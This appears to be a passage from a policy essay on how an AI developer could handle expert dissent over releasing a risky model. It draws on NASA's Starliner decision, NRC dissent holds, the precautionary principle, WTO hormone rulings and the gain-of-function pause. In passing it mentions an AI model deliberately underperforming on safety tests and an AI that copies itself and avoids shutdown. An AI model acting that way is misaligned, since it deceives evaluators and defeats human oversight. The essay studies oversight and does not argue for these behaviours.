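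Rumours spread of formal dissents. NASA officials replied that there was no decision yet for anyone to dissent from, and that most people wanted more data. On August 24, the agency's leaders decided to bring the capsule back empty. Managers who couldn't agree on how dangerous the capsule was had taken the safer course while one was available. Officials later called the decision unanimous, so the case is not a clear test of formal dissent. After a long delay, the two astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

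Starliner landed safely in September, but one of the crew capsule's twelve thrusters failed on the way. Steve Stich, the programme's manager, said a backup had prevented any loss of performance and astronauts aboard would have returned safely. But NASA's investigation report, published in February 2026, found that the failure had left only one thruster for that direction of movement, and that losing that one too "would have resulted in a loss of crew", as quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*.

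NASA's decision is better defended by its situation in August than by the outcome. It could not estimate the risk then, and it had another way to bring the crew home. The safe landing doesn't prove that NASA was too cautious, for the same reason that *Discovery*'s return doesn't vindicate Griffin. The extra failure doesn't prove that the caution was well judged either, because it happened in a thruster of a different design from the ones that had worried the engineers.

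The investigators interviewed 66 people and found that strong personalities in the programme and at Boeing presented data too optimistically, which "discouraged dissenting views". One interviewee compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill", and some felt that NASA had to show the craft was unsafe rather than Boeing having to show it was safe. Stich had said in 2024 that the discussions were tense but not heated, but interviewees remembered yelling. In *Message from Jared Isaacman*, NASA's present administrator told staff that the disagreement had "deteriorated into unprofessional conduct".

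Discouraging dissent isn't quite the same as ignoring it, and the doubters eventually got the cautious decision. But NASA had a formal dissent procedure throughout, so the report is good evidence that the right to object doesn't guarantee a fair hearing. A hold before the launch might have done more good. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed test flights, and the investigators found that NASA accepted the risk of more failures without resolving the underlying problem.

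### Why a hold is not a veto

A reviewer who could object repeatedly would effectively have a veto. The agencies' rules contain most of what is needed to prevent this.

An objector has to give reasons that somebody else can check. If a reviewer writes only that the model feels dangerous, her colleagues should talk to her, but a judge has nothing to answer. This requirement excludes the private insight that Peter van Inwagen defended, though a reviewer with such a feeling could still describe the behaviour that prompted it and ask for a test.

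An independent judge, not the objector, decides whether the answer is good enough. This matters most, because a hold that lasted until the objector was satisfied could last forever.

Finally, nobody may stop the work twice on the same ground. The NRC won't reopen an issue it has already considered "unless significant new information is available". The programme's manager and the director of enforcement apply this test together, and specialists can advise them, so the office under challenge can't decide by itself that an objection is old.

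Suppose the developer adopts these rules and sets deadlines. Any objection puts a release on hold, and the judge must answer within 21 business days, the longest of the NRC's new targets. The objector then has 5 business days to appeal, and the appeal takes at most 10. A single ground for objection can therefore delay the release by 36 business days, or about seven weeks. Without the bar on repeats, the same objector could start again the next business day.

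The bar doesn't stop reviewers from objecting on different grounds one after another. If each of the ten reviewers waited for the last objection to fail before raising a new one, they could hold the release for 360 business days, or about 17 months. The developer can prevent this by requiring all objections within a week of the panel's vote and having judges consider them together. After that week, only new evidence could start another hold.

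Resolving objections quickly matters because mistaken ones will be common. The reviewers assumed earlier would object to about two of the developer's five safe models each year. If each objection delayed a release by 21 business days, the delays would total about two months a year. On the NRC's old timetable, with an appeal each time, they would total about 22 months.

A hold has the greatest advantage over counting votes when only one reviewer has seen the danger. In the earlier example, that reviewer objects 60% of the time and the other nine rarely do. A rule that requires three objections would pass about 95% of such models, while a one-objection hold would bring the decisive evidence to a judge in 60% of cases.

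With the same losses and odds as before, the three-objection rule would result in an average loss of about 0.49 per model, barely below the 0.50 from releasing everything. A month's hold after any objection would reduce the loss to about 0.24 if the judge always recognised the decisive evidence and never stopped a safe model. If the judge recognised it only half the time, the loss would be about 0.38. The two rules can also work together, with one objection triggering a hold and three triggering a longer stop.

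People will argue about what counts as new evidence. A fresh test result or an accident with a similar model clearly does, but a longer version of the same memo doesn't. A second expert who raises the same objection is harder to classify. Her objection adds nothing if she copied it, but it is evidence if she reached it independently. Further training is also a reason to look again, because the judge's answer was about the model before the developer changed it.

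### One objection from start to finish

The executive has announced that she will release the model, and the statistician wants to stop her. He first goes to the head of testing, who agrees that forty volunteers is a small trial but says a larger one would take two months. They get no further, so he files an objection disputing the finding that the model is below the threshold. He argues that the trial was too small and that nobody checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming. If he is right, he writes, the developer may be about to release a model that needs stronger safeguards. He asks for a check for underperformance and a trial with 200 volunteers.

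The release stops that day, and other work on the model continues. An official outside the product division confirms that the objection is about the release, includes reasons and makes no point that has already been answered. By the fourth business day she has appointed a panel, with a chair from another division, a university biosecurity specialist and a statistician whom the objector suggested. The panel and the objector agree that the question is whether the trial shows that the model gives a novice no significant help.

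The panel asks engineers to spend eight days trying to get better work out of the model, partly by training it on similar tasks. The model does no better, so the panel finds no sign that it was holding back. The panel agrees with the statistician about the size of the trial and recommends the larger trial on the sixteenth day.

The judge is a board member with no part in the product. On the twentieth day she replies in writing that the trial can't support the finding. She won't allow a general release until the larger trial is over, but she lets the developer offer the model to 300 vetted customers because the developer can monitor them and withdraw their access. The statistician appeals three days later, arguing that one malicious customer would be enough to cause harm. On the thirty-first day, the chair of the board's safety committee orders the developer to have staff review every biology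 request from those customers, and otherwise upholds the decision.

The limited release goes ahead after about six weeks. The statistician still thinks it's a mistake, but he can't delay it again by repeating his point about the first trial.

When the larger trial ends, 10 of the 100 volunteers who worked alone have produced a workable plan, compared with 30 of the 100 who had the model. A gap that size would very rarely arise by chance, so the statistician has new evidence. He files another dissent, this time against the limited release as well as the general one, and both stop until somebody answers him.

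The judge would handle his colleagues' objections differently. She could settle the policy analyst's by ruling on what "significant help" means. The former regulator's is harder to settle, because no trial can show whether a hundred expected deaths are acceptable. She would have to write and sign an explanation of why the medical benefits justify them. The release would go ahead even if the former regulator found her reasons appalling.

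### Processing dissent and carrying on

An organisation can follow every step of such a procedure and still do what it had already planned to do. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, studied the dissent channels of American federal agencies. *Stifling Dissent*, its report, describes "few public success stories" in which using a channel led to change or serious reconsideration. Some channels are only a way to tell leaders that somebody disagrees. Others, mostly in agencies where the disputes are technical, lead to an investigation and a conclusion. Even at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has the second kind, the office that took the disputed position usually writes the answer.

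A partial reply is that a dissent channel's successes are hard to see. A manager who knows she will have to answer an objection in writing may change her plan before anybody files one, and no agency would count that as a success. This effect is plausible, but nobody can measure it, so it shouldn't persuade a sceptic.

The written record is a better reply, because it gives outsiders something to check. In a letter of September 18, 2026, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers questioned the NRC's chairman about his agency's wholesale rewriting of its regulations. They also asked for non-concurrences that staff had filed, documents that would not exist if staff had objected only in conversation.

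This protection would be weaker at an AI company. People can request the NRC's records under the Freedom of Information Act, which doesn't cover private firms. Anthropic's staff can comment on its Risk Reports, but their comments don't put work on hold, and outsiders would see them only if the company chose to share them or a law required it. A developer that wanted its answers to be credible could send every objection and reply in full to an outside reviewer or regulator, and remove sensitive details only from the public version.

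The hold also changes managers' incentives. If work continues during the review, they lose little by answering slowly or badly. If the release has to wait, they want a quick answer that will survive an appeal. But they also have a reason to resent the objector and pressure the judge. The NRC forbids reprisals against objectors, yet in 2018 it commissioned a study of reprisal and the fear of it among its staff. A developer with a hold would need stronger protection than the NRC's, for the judge as well as the objector. If an executive could choose the judge and end the judge's career, the judge would have good reason to rule that every objection had been answered.

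## Whether precaution requires a pause or only allows one

People who want to hold a model back while experts argue often appeal to the precautionary principle, the norm that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious harm. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments at a United Nations conference agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", they would not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" to protect the environment.

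Under Principle 15, a minister may not use scientific disagreement as a reason to do nothing about a serious threat, but may do nothing if the only available measure would cost too much. The principle doesn't specify how much evidence of a threat is enough, which measure to take or who has to prove what. The executive in the invented case would follow its spirit if she released the model because she had examined the risk and found it small, but not if she released it because her reviewers couldn't agree.

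Principle 15 is a weak form of precaution, under which uncertainty doesn't excuse inaction. The strong form forbids an activity until someone has shown that it is safe. The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, comes close to this. Under the Charter, activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature "should not proceed" where the possible harm is "not fully understood". When qualified experts have seen the same evidence and still disagree about a danger, hardly anyone could claim to understand it fully. Disagreement is therefore enough to trigger the strong form, which turns the burden-of-proof argument for a pause into a general rule. The weak form allows the executive to pause but doesn't require her to.

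### A ban on hormone-treated beef

Trade judges have had to decide how far a government may rely on scientists who disagree with most of their colleagues. The European Community banned meat from cattle fattened with any of six hormones, and the United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO members may restrict food imports to protect health, but Article 5.1 of their agreement on food safety requires them to base the restriction on a risk assessment. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, ruled on the case in its report *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998).

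In paragraph 194, the appeal judges held that a risk assessment doesn't have to reach a single conclusion or follow the majority of scientists. Most governments rely on mainstream opinion, but equally responsible ones may act in good faith on a "divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources". The judges thought this especially reasonable when a danger to life seemed clear and imminent. The paragraph allows a government to act on a minority view but doesn't require it to.

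The European ban failed anyway. Most of the studies the Community relied on had concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. Others linked the hormones to cancer in general but hadn't examined the traces left in meat, so the judges found those studies relevant but not specific enough (paragraphs 199–200).

Dr Lucier estimated that of every million women, about 110,000 would get breast cancer, one of them from eating meat containing oestrogens used to promote growth. The judges noted that this could mean up to 371 cancers in the European Union, but they got that number by applying a rate for women to the whole population of 371 million. They still decided in paragraph 198 that his opinion couldn't outweigh the studies, because he hadn't carried out or supervised research on hormone residues in meat. By that standard, the epidemiologist's general knowledge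 of epidemics wouldn't be enough to support her 1 in 500, and she would need work on the laboratory steps that she thinks are easy.

The Community had more success arguing that some farmers would ignore good practice. The judges agreed that a government may consider such dangers (paragraphs 205–206), which matters for AI because developers' fears about biological weapons are also fears of misuse. But the Community had never properly assessed how often farmers misused the hormones or what harm followed, so the argument wasn't enough to justify the ban (paragraph 208).

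The judges had almost no evidence about the sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate. The United States and Canada knew of assessments but declined to hand them over because they were confidential. The Community lost on that hormone too, since it had no risk assessment of its own (paragraph 201). Under the strong form of precaution, the missing studies would have counted against the countries that wanted to sell the meat.

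### When a minority view is good enough

The Community commissioned new assessments, and in 2003 it relied on them to ban meat treated with one hormone, oestradiol-17β. The same directive provisionally banned meat treated with the other five. The United States and Canada kept their trade sanctions, and the dispute returned to the WTO's appeal judges in *United States* (2008), usually known as *Continued Suspension*.

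The lower panel had consulted six scientists. When they disagreed, it had sometimes followed the majority and sometimes the opinion it found most specific and best argued. The appeal judges held that the panel should instead have determined whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" supported the European assessment (paragraph 590). They said it was not the panel's job to decide which scientists were right, and that a majority among its experts was not a proper basis for judging the assessment (paragraphs 597–598).

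Paragraph 591 sets the standard for a minority view. The view must come from a qualified and respected source, and the work must be rigorous enough to count as legitimate science in its field, even if most people in the field think the conclusion is wrong. The conclusion must also follow from the evidence, and the assessment must justify the particular restriction the government has chosen.

The testimony of Dr Guttenplan, one of the six, shows why the questions judges ask experts matter. He agreed with two colleagues that the meat posed no appreciable risk of cancer. But he also thought the Europeans had thoroughly identified possible harms, that the evidence of actual harm was weak, and that the potential for harm "seems reasonable". The appeal judges held that the panel should have explained why his testimony didn't support the European position (paragraphs 612–613).

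The executive could use the same distinction. She can't tell whether the epidemiologist is right, and asking the six who voted yes whether they agree with the epidemiologist would only repeat the vote. She could instead ask them whether a competent specialist could reach the epidemiologist's conclusion from the evidence cited. If most say yes, the epidemiologist's position is a respectable minority view, and the executive may reasonably act on it. If they say the epidemiologist has misread a study, the executive can check whether they are right.

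The appeal judges reversed the panel's finding against the oestradiol ban but didn't declare the ban lawful, because the facts were too contested for them to decide that themselves (paragraph 620). The case therefore sets a standard for minority science but gives no example of a ban that met it.

### Divided opinion and missing evidence

Under Article 5.7 of the WTO's food safety agreement, a member that can't complete a risk assessment because "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient" may adopt a provisional measure based on what it does know. It must then look for the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time.

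The Community argued, in effect, that any measure without an adequate risk assessment behind it must fall under Article 5.7. The appeal judges disagreed, holding that scientific controversy is not enough by itself to make evidence insufficient (paragraph 677). If scientists have plenty of evidence but interpret it differently, a government can still assess the risk and may rely on the minority view. Evidence is insufficient when gaps in it prevent a sufficiently objective assessment. A government also cannot call evidence insufficient merely because more research is possible, since more research is always possible (paragraph 702).

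A dissenting expert can still reveal a gap in the evidence. The judges allowed a provisional measure when a qualified and respected view casts doubt on whether the existing evidence supports the accepted conclusion. They thought the lower panel had been too strict in requiring a "critical mass" of new evidence that overturned basic assumptions (paragraphs 703–705).

The statistician's objection fits Article 5.7 well because he thinks a trial with forty volunteers can't support any estimate, and can name the missing evidence. The epidemiologist has an estimate and a reason for it, so hers is a minority view of the risk, which could justify a restriction with no fixed end if it met the standard in paragraph 591. Neither rule would help the policy analyst or the former regulator, because they don't dispute the science.

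A government that uses Article 5.7 should be able to say what evidence is missing and how it intends to get it, although it doesn't have to promise results (paragraph 679). The WTO's judges described the lack of sufficient evidence as temporary. A provisional ban under these rules is therefore very close to a pause.

### A duty to consider dissenters

WTO law allows a government to follow a scientific minority, but Germany's Atomic Energy Act goes further. Under the Act, officials may license a reactor only if the operator takes "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology", in a translation published by the University of Texas School of Law.

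Winter (2013), in *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany*, explains how the courts have read this condition. If a safeguard is scientifically necessary but engineers can't yet build it, officials must refuse the licence. The operator has to supply the relevant information and loses if that information is inadequate. Officials must consider dissenting scientific opinions as well as mainstream ones. Winter, a law professor who has acted as counsel in nuclear cases, traces this last duty to a 1985 judgment of the Federal Administrative Court on a reactor planned at Wyhl.

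Officials must consider dissenting experts, but they don't have to agree with them. At Wyhl, a lower court ruled that the reactor's pressure vessel needed a concrete shell in case it burst. Higher courts overruled it for exaggerating the safety requirements, and the licence stood. The plant was never finished, because the state government refused further permits after continuing public protest.

In a case about a store for spent nuclear fuel at Brunsbüttel, Germany's Federal Administrative Court restated that the licensing authority alone is responsible for assessing the risk and deciding which risks people must accept (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2008). Judges check only whether the authority had enough data and took account of the state of science at the time (paragraph 25). Officials would presumably fail that check if they ignored a serious dissenting study, but would probably pass if they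 had studied it and given good reasons for rejecting it.

The duty also has an upper limit. In a 1978 decision on a reactor at Kalkar, Germany's constitutional court held that nobody can demand "absolute safety", because that would overestimate what people can know and rule out licensing any technology. Citizens have to accept risks below a certain level, which lawyers call residual risk. According to Winter, experts commonly took this to mean that a core meltdown with a containment leak had to be less likely than about one in a million per reactor per year. Experts revised their assumptions after the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

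German law therefore treats unproven safety more strictly than expert disagreement. A dissenting expert can oblige the authority to look again, and if she exposes a gap in the operator's case, the authority must refuse the licence because of that gap. Of these norms, this one comes closest to a duty to pause, but the statistician couldn't stop a reactor under it just by being unconvinced.

German politicians have gone further than the courts. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, the federal government shut the country's seven oldest reactors for three months of safety checks and kept an eighth, which was already idle, out of service. The operators objected that an accident in Japan hadn't made German reactors any more dangerous. Parliament then closed all eight permanently. Winter mentions both the chancellor's doubts about nuclear power and the governing parties' fear of losing coming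 elections. Parliament was entitled to do this, but anyone who agrees to a temporary stop may reasonably ask what will keep it from becoming permanent.

### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, accepts the weak form of precaution but argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form is useless as a guide because precautions carry risks too. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market until somebody proves it safe may let patients die who would have benefited from it. A government that closes nuclear plants may end up burning more coal. If nobody may act until the action has been shown to be safe, the regulator may not release the drug, withhold it or do anything in between, because none of these options has been shown to be safe. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they focus on the dangers that come easily to mind and neglect the rest.

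Critics also see dangers in an AI pause, such as lost treatments or a less careful rival taking the lead. If an executive must avoid every course that a qualified person thinks might be disastrous, she can neither release a model nor hold it back.

Supporters of the strong form can reply that it was never meant to cover every choice. A reactor's operator has to show that the reactor is safe, but nobody has to show that doing without it is safe. German judges wouldn't hear arguments that the country didn't need the electricity, so they weighed neither the benefits of building a reactor nor the harm of refusing one. Such a rule gives clear answers, but it is fair only if lawmakers have good reason to think that wrongly refusing a licence is less dangerous than wrongly granting one. They could think so about one power station among many, but much of the experts' dispute is about whether the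 same is true of pausing AI.

The philosopher Daniel Steel offers a better reply, which is to judge the dangers of the precaution by the same standard of evidence as the dangers of the activity. If the mere possibility of disaster were enough, it would rule out the pause as well as the release, because a rival might cause a disaster if the release is paused. That standard is too low to be useful. Under a higher one, only one of the dangers may still count. The WTO's judges also excluded the theoretical uncertainty that always remains because no scientist can prove that a substance will never do harm. Someone who objects to a two-month pause would therefore have to explain which competitor is likely to get ahead in two months and why that would be dangerous.

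Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, defends choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond the outcome they can guarantee, and could hardly accept some outcomes of the other options. A short pause in the invented case might qualify, because its worst outcome is probably much less bad than a million deaths. The second condition is doubtful, though, because the gains include patients' lives. For superintelligence, Gardiner's rule has the same problem as Huw Price's, because stopping might also end in catastrophe. Sunstein himself supports special precautions against catastrophes if officials also consider the dangers those precautions create.

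Weighing the dangers on both sides can still lead to a decision. Suppose the model's medical uses would save 1,000 lives over the next year, spread evenly. The epidemiologist's colleagues put the risk of an attack that kills a million people at 100 expected deaths, so by their estimate releasing the model would save 900 lives on balance. She puts it at 2,000, which means releasing the model would lose 1,000 lives on balance. Pausing for a two-month inquiry that could establish who is right would lose about 150 lives if her colleagues are right and save 1,000 if she is. The executive should therefore pause if she gives the epidemiologist more than about a 13% chance of being right. Holding the model back for the whole year without an inquiry would be justified only if she put that chance above 47%.

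The calculation assumes that the inquiry works and that the harms can be estimated, and critics of a pause could fairly add the deaths that a rival's model might cause. Still, as with the divided panel earlier, the calculation can justify a short pause but not a long one. Sunstein's objection is strongest against an open-ended pause, because the harm from waiting keeps growing and the pause has no set purpose.

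### What a company can borrow

WTO law does not require a company to justify pausing its own model. It limits governments because an import ban restricts other people's business, and it requires a risk assessment to protect exporters from governments that use health as a pretext. Unless a contract or a law prevents it, an executive can hold back her product on a hunch. The hormones cases are still useful to her for their method of telling a serious minority view from a weak one, and for the rule that a provisional stop should come with a plan for finding the missing evidence.

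An AI company executive shouldn't claim the deference that German judges give to the authority licensing power plants. That authority's officials don't sell the electricity, and the judges still check their data. The executive is both the applicant and the authority, so she needs an independent judge more than those officials do.

Access to evidence matters more inside a company than it did at the WTO. The European Community had its own laboratories and still lost on melengestrol acetate when its opponents withheld their studies. An outside expert who suspects a model is dangerous usually can't run the decisive test without the developer's help. If the developer dismisses her objection as too general while refusing her the access she needs to make it specific, it is relying on a gap in the evidence that it created. The developer should either give her access or treat the gap as a reason to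 hold back, as German officials would with an operator who failed to provide the information.

Finally, a government that follows a scientific minority chooses how much risk its own citizens will bear, and they can vote it out. The executive is choosing for people who have no say in her company. That gives her good reason to be more cautious than the WTO's rules would require of a government, especially about the former regulator's question of how many deaths are acceptable. But her pause would bind only her own company, whereas a government's ban binds every seller in its market. The danger that a less careful rival will go first therefore matters more to her decision than to a regulator's.

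## Whether a pause would end the disagreement

If the executive paused until her ten reviewers agreed, and they never did, she would have cancelled the model without ever deciding to. How likely that is depends on what leads experts to agree. Researchers have tested how argument affects people who disagree about AI, and the American government once stopped funding a line of virus research for three years while scientists disagreed about it.

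### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration run in April and May 2023 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. In such a study, opponents have to show that they can describe each other's views fairly, and then agree on what evidence would change their minds.

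The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The eleven sceptics were two specialists and nine superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records on short-range questions.

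The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. Both groups read background material and debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with somebody from the other side. The sceptics could also question specialists from DeepMind, from a British government research agency and from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

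| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the end of the project, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the other group. The discussions probably changed minds even less than the medians imply. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. That shift would have happened without the project.

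In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the arguments the other side had made. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main cause of the disagreement, though they grant that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

The institute chose these people because they disagreed widely, so the study can't show how much members of an ordinary review panel would change their views. The result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes that reviewers will agree if the executive gives them two months to talk.

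### Evidence that would have moved them

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would come by 2030 and change their estimates. They and the organisers proposed about 250 and made quick forecasts on 33. For each, participants estimated the probability of a yes and the probability of catastrophe given a yes. The organisers could then calculate how much the answer should narrow their disagreement on average.

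One of the best questions was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers measured the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant at 22.7 percentage points. Learning the answer would be expected to reduce that gap by roughly 5%, to about 21.5 points.

Part of the reason is that someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently think they have more than a one in ten chance of learning something that would raise their estimate to 1%, because a tenth of 1% is already 0.1%. Sceptics must therefore expect to remain sceptical, even if there is evidence that would alarm them.

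The 5% is also an average over both possible answers. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them. Worried participants would be somewhat reassured if years went by without such demonstrations. But the worried group's best questions were mainly about whether researchers could make AI pursue the goals its makers intended, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. An inquiry designed around one group's doubts might not have interested the other group.

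The two sides were closer on some other questions. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 1%, and the median worried participant put it at 32%. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of this and a 25% chance should get the same policy response, because both are far too high. People who think this way could agree to pause, or to end a pause, without agreeing on a probability.

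### Three years of results

The collaboration followed up the institute's persuasion tournament of June to October 2022, in which the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years at 12%, and the superforecasters put it at 2.13%. The organisers rewarded participants for persuasive arguments, but neither group moved the other much.

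Some of the tournament's shorter-range forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that have known answers. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI ability, including this one, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, superforecasters by more.

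Three years of results didn't show whom to trust about long-run risks such as extinction. The experts did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across the full set of questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons. More importantly, participants' accuracy on the short-range questions was almost unrelated to how dangerous they thought the future was. The sample is small, and the next batch of answers isn't due until 2030.

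The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a separate group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, so its newer figures can't show whether the original participants have changed their minds. On timing, though, experts and superforecasters now give similar forecasts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median member of each group gives an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match skilled professionals across almost all mental work, will exist before 2100. The median superforecaster expects an AI to reliably complete software tasks that take an expert eight hours by 2028, and the median expert expects this by 2030. In 2022, the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts.

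People can agree about how capable AI will become and still disagree about how dangerous it will be. In the 2023 collaboration, the median sceptic put the chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 at 90%, slightly above the worried group's 88%. The two groups' estimates of the chance of catastrophe still differed more than a hundredfold. Estimates of the danger remain far apart. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 2% by 2050, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei has given a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. These figures describe different events, so they can't measure the gap exactly.

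Even if a pause brought all the experts to the same view, they could still be very unsure that it was right. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more pessimistic that time will help resolve the disagreement. When they republished their 2024 essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), they wrote that estimates of extinction risk were no more rigorous than two years earlier. The tournament's results support them, at least for now.

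### What kind of disagreement it is

Whether waiting could help also depends on what the experts disagree about. If they want different things, more evidence won't bring them together. *Why They Disagree*, which first appeared in December 2025, analyzes podcast interviews and traces the dispute over AI and catastrophe mainly to differing beliefs about causes and forecasts.

Koçak and colleagues had two language models work separately through summaries of 491 episodes, and a third reconcile the results. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments in pairs to find claims that couldn't both be true. They marked a clash as a root disagreement if it would remain after the speakers had settled the others. If one kind of claim contributes disproportionately to disagreement, it should make up a larger share of the root disagreements than of the premises.

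| Kind of claim, in arguments about AI and catastrophe | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Present or past facts | 39% | 19% |
| Values | 17% | 11% |

By contrast, a third of the disagreements about AI companions were over values. One guest thought an artificial friend could remedy loneliness. Another accepted that it might make people feel less lonely but denied that it offered the kind of connection people need.

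The method has other weak points besides its unusual sample. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they checked whether the arguments matched the summaries, not whether the models had identified the right root disagreements. Most of the paired guests never answered each other, and a real conversation might have resolved some disagreements and revealed new ones. The models also had to guess at premises the guests left unstated, including many of their values.

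Koçak and colleagues note that the adversarial collaboration, in which opponents did talk to each other, also found that the dispute was mostly about how the world works. They hope that forecasts will converge as evidence arrives and that research can narrow disagreements about causes. That is reasonable, but they don't say how long it would take. In the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy, a general halt to development would cut off the evidence about how fast AI's abilities will advance, and nobody wants to test whether people could recover from a failure. Researchers could still study existing models and work on theory, as supporters of a halt want. But theory didn't much impress the sceptics in the collaboration, so it might take a very large advance to convince them.

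### Three years without money for risky virus research

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new abilities. The disputed kind makes a virus deadlier or easier to catch, so that scientists can learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. In 2011 it emerged that teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

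The argument returned in the summer of 2014, after a series of accidents at American government laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax. The Cambridge Working Group, whose members included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, wanted scientists to curtail experiments that created potential pandemic viruses until someone had objectively assessed the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that researchers could do the work safely and needed it to understand disease.

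Their estimates were even further apart than those of the epidemiologist and her colleagues. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, calculated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier thought the risk in his own laboratory was many orders of magnitude smaller.

On October 17, 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers with existing grants to stop such work voluntarily. The pause was to last until the government had consulted widely and adopted a new policy, whether or not the two groups agreed.

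During the pause, the government's biosecurity advisory board held public meetings, and the National Academies ran two symposiums. The National Institutes of Health paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, for an assessment of more than a thousand pages. Gryphon's analysts mostly compared the risk of altered viruses with that of natural ones, because records of laboratory accidents were too poor to estimate absolute risk reliably. In May 2016 the board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. Meanwhile, the institutes let about half of the 21 stopped projects resume, including work on MERS that could help with treatments.

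The pause ended on December 19, 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a procedure for a panel of officials from different fields to review any proposal likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic virus before the department funded it. The scientists were still divided. In 2019 Lipsitch and Inglesby protested when they learned that the panel had approved flu experiments by Kawaoka's and Fouchier's groups without publishing its reasons. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

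The pause produced a narrower definition of the dangerous work and a procedure for judging it, but no agreement. If its end had depended on agreement, it would probably have continued until at least 2025, and the projects that the institutes exempted would have needed exceptions to a rule with no foreseeable end. Critics could fairly answer that officials replaced the pause with a weak, private review, and that the government can easily do a poor job of meeting a condition that it can meet by itself. The pause also covered only American government funding, so researchers elsewhere could continue with other funding, much as an AI developer's rivals could.

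### Asking a question that tests can answer

Participants in the tournament and the collaboration argued about the rest of the century without running any experiments. Scientists who collaborate with opponents on new studies seem to change their minds a little more often. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), about 34% of answers described a change of belief, 24% described no change, and 41% described a more complicated outcome. Several respondents in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. Respondents were judging their own open-mindedness, so the survey may overstate how often beliefs changed, but even so, most answers didn't describe a clear change.

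Tests of one model could settle only part of a disagreement about risk over the century. The epidemiologist's estimate is 20 times her colleagues'. Suppose this is because she thinks the laboratory steps after planning are ten times as likely to succeed and expects twice as many people to try to build a weapon. During a pause, the developer could have volunteers attempt the steps with a harmless microbe. The results could settle the tenfold difference, but they wouldn't show how many people will try, so the experts would still differ by a factor of two.

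That may be close enough, because the pause can end once the reviewers' remaining disagreement about the danger no longer affects the decision. On the earlier assumption that the model's medical uses would save 1,000 lives in a year, everyone should favour release if the test supports her colleagues, since she would then expect about 200 deaths and they would expect 100. If it supports her, she would expect 2,000 and they would expect 1,000, so on both estimates the release would kill at least as many people as it saved. They would still disagree about release only if the steps turned out to be between five and ten times as likely to succeed as her colleagues had thought.

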